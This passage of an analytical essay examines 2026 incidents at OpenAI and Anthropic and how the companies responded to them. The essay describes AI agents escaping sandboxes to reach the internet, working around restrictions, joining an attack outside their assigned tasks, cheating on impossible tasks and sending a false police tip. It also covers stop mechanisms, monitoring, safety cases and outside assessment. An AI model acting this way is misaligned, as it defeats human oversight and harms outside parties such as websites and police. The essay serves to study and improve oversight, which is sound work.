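A similar event followed on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours. If the August rule applied to this alert, OpenAI took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers.

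OpenAI paused employees' use of a new model built for long tasks after it worked around restrictions more than once. In one incident, each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to examine whole sequences of actions.

### A central stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It operates in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop.

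The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job. Control Room speeds up only the carrying out of that decision, and it is unclear how much of the delay on 20 September was spent on that and how much on deciding. OpenAI has removed the need for a decision in one type of event. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and security staff receive a call. Even 35 seconds can be too long, as the deletion of a company's database in nine seconds showed, so the barriers still have to hold until the job stops.

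### Review before each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI described its controls from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. Before each move, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. Research can involve larger experiments than public use does. In one case, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

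Once employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation protects much less. Before this stage, OpenAI tests how easily people can monitor the model and how it behaves, including whether it gets around security restrictions. Public release also exposes the model to users who deliberately try to cause harm, so OpenAI adds outside tests for its most capable models and investigates suspicious accounts.

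This scheme fills the largest gap in the earlier policy, which set few requirements for a model before release. It is less clear who can block a model from moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions at each stage and that a board committee oversees them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, senior management could reject the group's advice, so its members did not have the power of the US Navy's submarine inspectors. Employees have gained some influence over disclosure, since any of them can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the advisory group settles any disagreement.

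### Anthropic's October report and its delays

In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

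In July, one of the models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was already about a month old when Anthropic expressed confidence in its guardrails. If most of the delay was in detection, the company did not yet know about the tip and was confident partly because it had not looked in the right place.

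On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

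Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The estimate is a reason not to expect one company's pause to slow the field much. It does not measure what Anthropic's engineers can repair in six weeks, and making those repairs was the pause's stated purpose.

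The 14-day wait gives staff time to notice a fault before the model helps build its successor. Its value depends on how fast they notice faults, and a problem like the Philadelphia tip, which took two months to come out, could easily go unnoticed for more than 14 days.

### The failures by control condition

Leveson's four control conditions (goal, action, model and observability) help to separate these failures, although neither company uses them.

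| Failure | Company | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The main policy required safeguards during development only for "Critical" models | OpenAI | Goal |
| Staff saw models escape in May and let the evaluation run | OpenAI | Model |
| Monitoring did not cover every run with tools | OpenAI | Observability |
| Work continued for two and a half hours after a person began checking an alert | OpenAI | Action |
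| Two months passed before a false police tip came to light | Anthropic | Observability |

The entry for May is the least certain. Perhaps the staff thought the escape was harmless, which would be a failure of the model condition. Or they may have recognised the danger but lacked the authority to stop the evaluation, or cared more about finishing it. Training would help in the first case, but not in the others.

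Some evidence suggests that people misunderstood the danger. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who sees only a security flaw will repair it and restart the test, even though a model that looks for flaws is a reason to leave the test off. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report includes none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can only guess why the May evaluation continued.

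### What a safety case must contain

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation explaining their reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

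Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), established practice is that the developer must state what the system is for and where it will operate, identify the hazards, assess and control them, and set an acceptable level of risk. The safety case then sets out claims about safety, the evidence for them, and an argument for why that evidence is good enough. Work on the document starts with the system's development and continues until the system goes out of use.

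The main claim in a safety case for the July tests might have been that no agent could reach the internet, supported by a list of barriers and the results of attempts to get through them. The manager writing it would have had to explain why the barriers would hold against thousands of agents with some of their safeguards switched off, and why the escape in May did not contradict the claim. A manager who could not explain this would have had a good reason to postpone the tests.

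In March 2026, before the incident, Feakins and colleagues published a paper criticising the safety cases that AI researchers had proposed. They mainly object that most of these cases begin at the end of development, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engines are also tested, for instance for bird strikes, but their safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues also found an AI example that contained a claim that a system posed no risk of a new type of cyberattack, and some evidence, but no argument connecting the two.

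The criticism matters because AI researchers point to the record of safety cases in other industries to justify using them. If AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use, that record is weak evidence that they will work.

Feakins and colleagues object to work that implies organisational and training culture matters only for less capable systems. They think more capable systems may need a safe organisation more. The July incident supports their view, since it involved highly capable models and depended partly on which runs OpenAI chose to monitor and how it handled warnings.

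OpenAI's guidelines partly address the main objection. They apply during training, well before release, but they call for separate documentation of each run. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate phases, because decisions in one phase affect the others. Some division seems unavoidable, since a company has to decide about one run at a time. The division would do less harm if each new document had to list the earlier claims that had turned out to be wrong.

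Some researchers doubt the value of safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation, has argued that they are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development, and they blame "paper safety" for the problems. Their reply describes good practice fairly, but it makes safety cases hard to criticise, because defenders can always blame a failure on someone not doing the safety case properly.

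### Outside assessors with limited access

On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its work from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The four outside organisations will examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

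Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

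These limits matter more for judging management than models. An assessor can test a monitoring system without talking to many people, but would need to interview staff and read old messages to learn why they let the May evaluation run. The NTSB's findings about Uber depended on interviews and company records. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access" to AI companies after serious incidents, required by law if the companies do not offer it.

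The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, by contrast, wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. The central questions would be what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. These questions are important, but an inquiry limited to them would again leave out the managers.

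### Missing management, or management that failed

There is a good case that the July incident shows a lack of safety management. OpenAI did not monitor all the runs that needed it, and its main policy placed few requirements on models in development. Afterwards, OpenAI built a central stop mechanism, planned to centralise its response to incidents, and extended the monitoring. The extension used a fifth more computing power, which suggests that much of this monitoring had been missing before.

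The warnings support the opposite reading. OpenAI had an advisory group, a board committee and a policy on models that evade oversight. Its staff saw an escape in May and were responding to a security incident two days before the new tests began. OpenAI could have postponed those tests without any new technology. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has evidence for both readings, because it reports that the models had "reduced safeguards" but also that they got out "despite existing controls".

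On balance, the lack of monitoring best explains why the attack could grow for days, and a failure to act on warnings best explains why the tests went ahead. The September alert and Anthropic's police tip fit the second explanation better, because both companies had people and procedures for responding but were slow. Knowing which warnings to act on was harder than it looks in hindsight. A company that runs thousands of experiments sees many odd results, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many signs like those in May led to no incident.

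Leveson's theory fits both readings, but what a company should do next depends on which one is correct. More monitoring would not help managers who continued after a warning. They would need a rule that certain types of warning stop the work, and someone with the authority to enforce it.

Both explanations also leave out the models. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, and at least one that refused. If the rest had refused too, the gaps in monitoring would have done no harm in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the things to understand about the incident, and METR found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by accident. Better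 training might have made these agents give up instead, but having a person check beforehand that the tasks could be solved might also have prevented the problem.

METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, besides those at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

A court may eventually obtain evidence that the investigators lacked. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's allegation, still unproven, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI's staff understood in May and early July, and a court can order the company to produce internal messages that its invited assessors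 are not allowed to read.
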